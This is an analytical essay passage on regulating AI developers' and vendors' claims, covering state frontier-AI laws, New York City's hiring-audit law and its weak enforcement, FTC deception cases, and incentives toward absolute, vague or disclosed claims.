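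California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a very high threshold of computing power. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them.

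New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies the same revenue threshold. Covered developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). False statements can bring penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

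Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and imposes similar duties. It adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could check whether staff followed the published framework before a release.

These laws make a framework more than a voluntary promise, and give outsiders a dated text to compare with a company's conduct. But the developer still writes most of the framework. A promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to delay any model that scores above a stated threshold. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks may therefore encourage them to promise less.

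The laws also don't cover most of the claims that outsiders test. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A false promise of complete redaction would rarely meet that definition, and the bank or clinic that made it is unlikely to be a frontier developer. Ordinary consumer protection law has to cover those cases.

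The federal government may challenge some state AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy saying that a company could be deceiving users if it steers a chatbot's answers towards undisclosed objectives, even to comply with a state law. Inside Privacy (2026) explains that the agency thinks federal law may override state laws that require this. The agency's main example is Colorado's law on discriminatory outcomes. The argument applies less well to laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks, because publishing one doesn't require a company to change any answers.

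### New York City's unchecked disclosures

New York City has had a narrower disclosure law since 2023. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The law requires a metric called the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employers must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum.

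In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. These are only potential because an auditor can't always tell from a website whether an employer uses a covered tool.

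The department relied mainly on complaints, and had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Job applicants seldom know which software rejected them, so they have little reason to complain. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline did not reach the right department, so applicants who tried to complain might not have got through.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) had found similar signs earlier. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the remaining employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

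These reviews mainly show whether documents exist. A published ratio of 0.95 could be wrong if the employer gave its auditor incomplete data, and someone would have to repeat the calculation to find out. The city defined a metric and required independent audits and published results, but it did too little checking for the public to rely on those results. A regulator could check far more for the same money by selecting employers at random and asking each for its data or a signed explanation of why the law doesn't apply.

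### Why companies publish absolutes

Companies rarely publish early drafts of their policies or explain why they chose one word over another. Most accounts of their motives are therefore inferences from what they published and what they stood to gain.

Yes-or-no questions on procurement forms probably encourage absolute claims. Suppose a hospital asks vendors, "Does your product remove all patient identifiers? Yes or no." A vendor whose tool catches 99.5% of identifiers has to answer "no", and looks no better than one whose tool catches 60%. If a competitor with the same tool answers "yes", the careful vendor may lose the contract. The hospital would learn more by asking what share of documents leaked an identifier, and in which test.

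An FTC case about sugar suggests that competitors affect how companies word their claims. In 1977 the FTC ordered C&H Sugar not to call its sugar superior to other granulated sugars without evidence. Eighteen years later the company asked to be allowed slogans such as "C&H tastes best" because its rivals were using similar ones, and the agency agreed. Tushnet points out that if C&H needed such slogans to compete, the slogans must have been influencing buyers. A redaction vendor whose rivals all advertise "complete privacy" is likely to feel the same pressure to match their claims.

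Worried parents may reward certainty in much the same way. "Parents will know if their child is in danger" is more comforting than "parents with linked accounts may receive some alerts", although the second describes ChatGPT's alerts more accurately. Researchers could easily test whether the first wording persuades more parents by showing each wording to a random half of a sample and asking whether they would let their child use the product.

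The penalties are often small compared with the possible gain. In May 2026 three marketing companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000 to settle FTC charges over a supposed AI tool for listening to conversations through smart devices. The agency alleged that they had no such tool. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the agency's thirteenth case since 2024 over deceptive claims about AI. The law firm adds that without a settlement the FTC would have needed two successive proceedings to get any money.

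Suppose an absolute claim brings in an extra $500,000 and carries a 1% chance (an invented figure) of a $930,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $9,300. Even if legal fees and bad publicity raised the cost tenfold, to $93,000, the claim would still pay. Many companies are more honest than this calculation assumes, but the threat of an FTC case may not deter the others.

DLA Piper also found that seven of the FTC's last eight cases involved claims made to other businesses. That fits the idea that business buyers reward strong claims, but it could equally reflect which cases the agency prefers to bring.

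### Why others hedge or say nothing

A large company with millions of users faces different odds. A 1% chance of paying what Oregon wants would be an expected cost of about $20 million. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the October suits against OpenAI followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. Sums like these give a company's lawyers a strong reason to remove "never" from a policy before the company publishes it.

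The most common compromise may be to keep a confident headline and put the exceptions elsewhere. Marketing staff get wording that sells, and lawyers get a sentence they can quote in court. LexisNexis's launch release followed this pattern, with "hallucination-free" in the headline and a weaker promise in the text, though outsiders don't know how the company chose that wording. This protects a company less than it might expect, because the FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading impression. Inside Privacy reports that in its 2026 proposal, the agency also wants disclosures to be prominent enough to change what users expect, not buried in terms of service.

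Companies can also narrow a claim by defining its key word. "Hallucination" may mean only an invented case, and "deleted" may mean removed from active servers. A narrow definition is useful if readers can see it next to the claim, as Texas now requires of Pieces. When the definition is on a separate page, the company benefits from customers reading the claim broadly and can still use the narrow definition to answer critics.

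If a company tests its filter and finds failures, a plaintiff can use the records to show that it knew its claim was false, which gives companies a reason not to test. The requirement to substantiate claims removes much of this advantage, because making a claim without evidence is itself a violation. A company can avoid both problems by publishing no claim, but this leaves its customers uninformed.

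### Does punishing false claims make policies vaguer?

Companies that can be punished for specific false claims might replace them with vague ones. For example, a company might stop saying that its filter "blocks 99% of attacks" and say instead that it offers "robust protection". This lowers the company's risk of being sued, but buyers no longer have a figure they can check.

The law on puffery gives this argument some support. Tushnet quotes a standard legal textbook that describes a seller's privilege "to lie his head off, so long as he says nothing specific". C&H Sugar's return to unprovable slogans is an example, although the company went back to them because of its competitors and with the regulator's permission.

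The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation*, which opposes strict rules, discusses cereal advertisements that told the public about diet and health. It says the first advertisements prompted competitors to make health claims too, and people learned more about what was in their food. It argues that regulators should weigh the harm of a false claim against the benefit of a true one. That is reasonable for breakfast cereal, where it judged the potential harm to be small, but the same weighing would justify requiring stronger evidence for claims about a tool that handles medical records.

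Several legal technology vendors replaced absolute promises with vaguer words, but Harvey published its hallucination rate, which is more specific than a slogan. These changes aren't evidence of the effect of punishment, because regulators had not taken action against these companies. Court cases, academic tests and better knowledge of the technology could all have contributed.

After the Workado case, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit advised companies to substantiate their claims, state clearly what a tool was trained for and disclose its limitations. A company that followed this advice would write a specific claim, such as "98% accurate on academic abstracts", rather than a vague one, if it had tests to support the figure. Nobody has published a count of how many companies chose precise wording after an FTC case and how many chose vague wording. Someone could produce one from archived pages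 by comparing how the wording of a company's rivals changed after each case with how wording changed in an industry that had no case.

A regulator can also discourage vague wording by asking people what they take it to mean. When the FTC studied "green" and "eco-friendly", 61% of consumers thought that such a product was made from recycled materials, and 27% thought that it had no negative environmental impact. Tushnet describes the resulting guidance, in which the FTC tells companies not to make unqualified environmental claims because they are unlikely to be able to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. Ferguson applies the same principle to "zero bias". A regulator could similarly survey parents about what "safe for teens" means to them. If a quarter took it to mean that the chatbot never discusses methods of self-harm, a company using the phrase would need evidence that its chatbot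 never does.

### Making silence harder

Surveys don't help when a company publishes nothing. Economists argue that companies should end up disclosing even without a law that requires it. Suppose ten redaction tools leak on 1%, 2% and so on up to 10% of documents, and each vendor can prove its own rate. Buyers who know this range assume that a silent vendor is average, at 5.5%. The five best vendors publish their rates to show that they are better. The remaining five now average 8%, so the vendors at 6% and 7% publish too. This continues until only the worst vendor is silent, and buyers can infer that its rate is 10%.

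The argument depends on buyers noticing when a seller discloses nothing, and on cheap, comparable tests that nobody can fake. Neither condition holds well for AI products. Even where testing was easy, some sellers have disclosed nothing. The economist Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Low-fat dressings had carried labels voluntarily, while most higher-fat ones had not. After the law changed, the fattiest dressings lost market share, which suggests that buyers had not fully worked out what a missing label meant.

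Mandatory disclosure can therefore give buyers information that voluntary disclosure does not. Hallucination is much harder to measure than fat, though, because two honest testers can disagree about whether a legal answer is false. If a law required every vendor to publish a "hallucination rate" without defining it, nobody could compare the figures.

A required metric needs at least a fixed definition, a description of the test cases and someone who repeats a sample of the tests. New York City's hiring law has a fixed definition but has lacked effective checking. Meta's housing-advertisement settlement has both a fixed definition and an outside reviewer, but its targets can still be gamed, so regulators should also keep some of the test cases secret.

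No state law yet requires anything like this from the average clinic or bank that deploys a chatbot, but large customers can require it themselves. A hospital's contract could require the vendor to test its tool on notes the hospital chooses, report the share with a missed identifier, and repeat the test after every major update. A vendor whose tool missed an identifier in 0.5% of documents could then report that rate instead of having to promise zero to win the sale.
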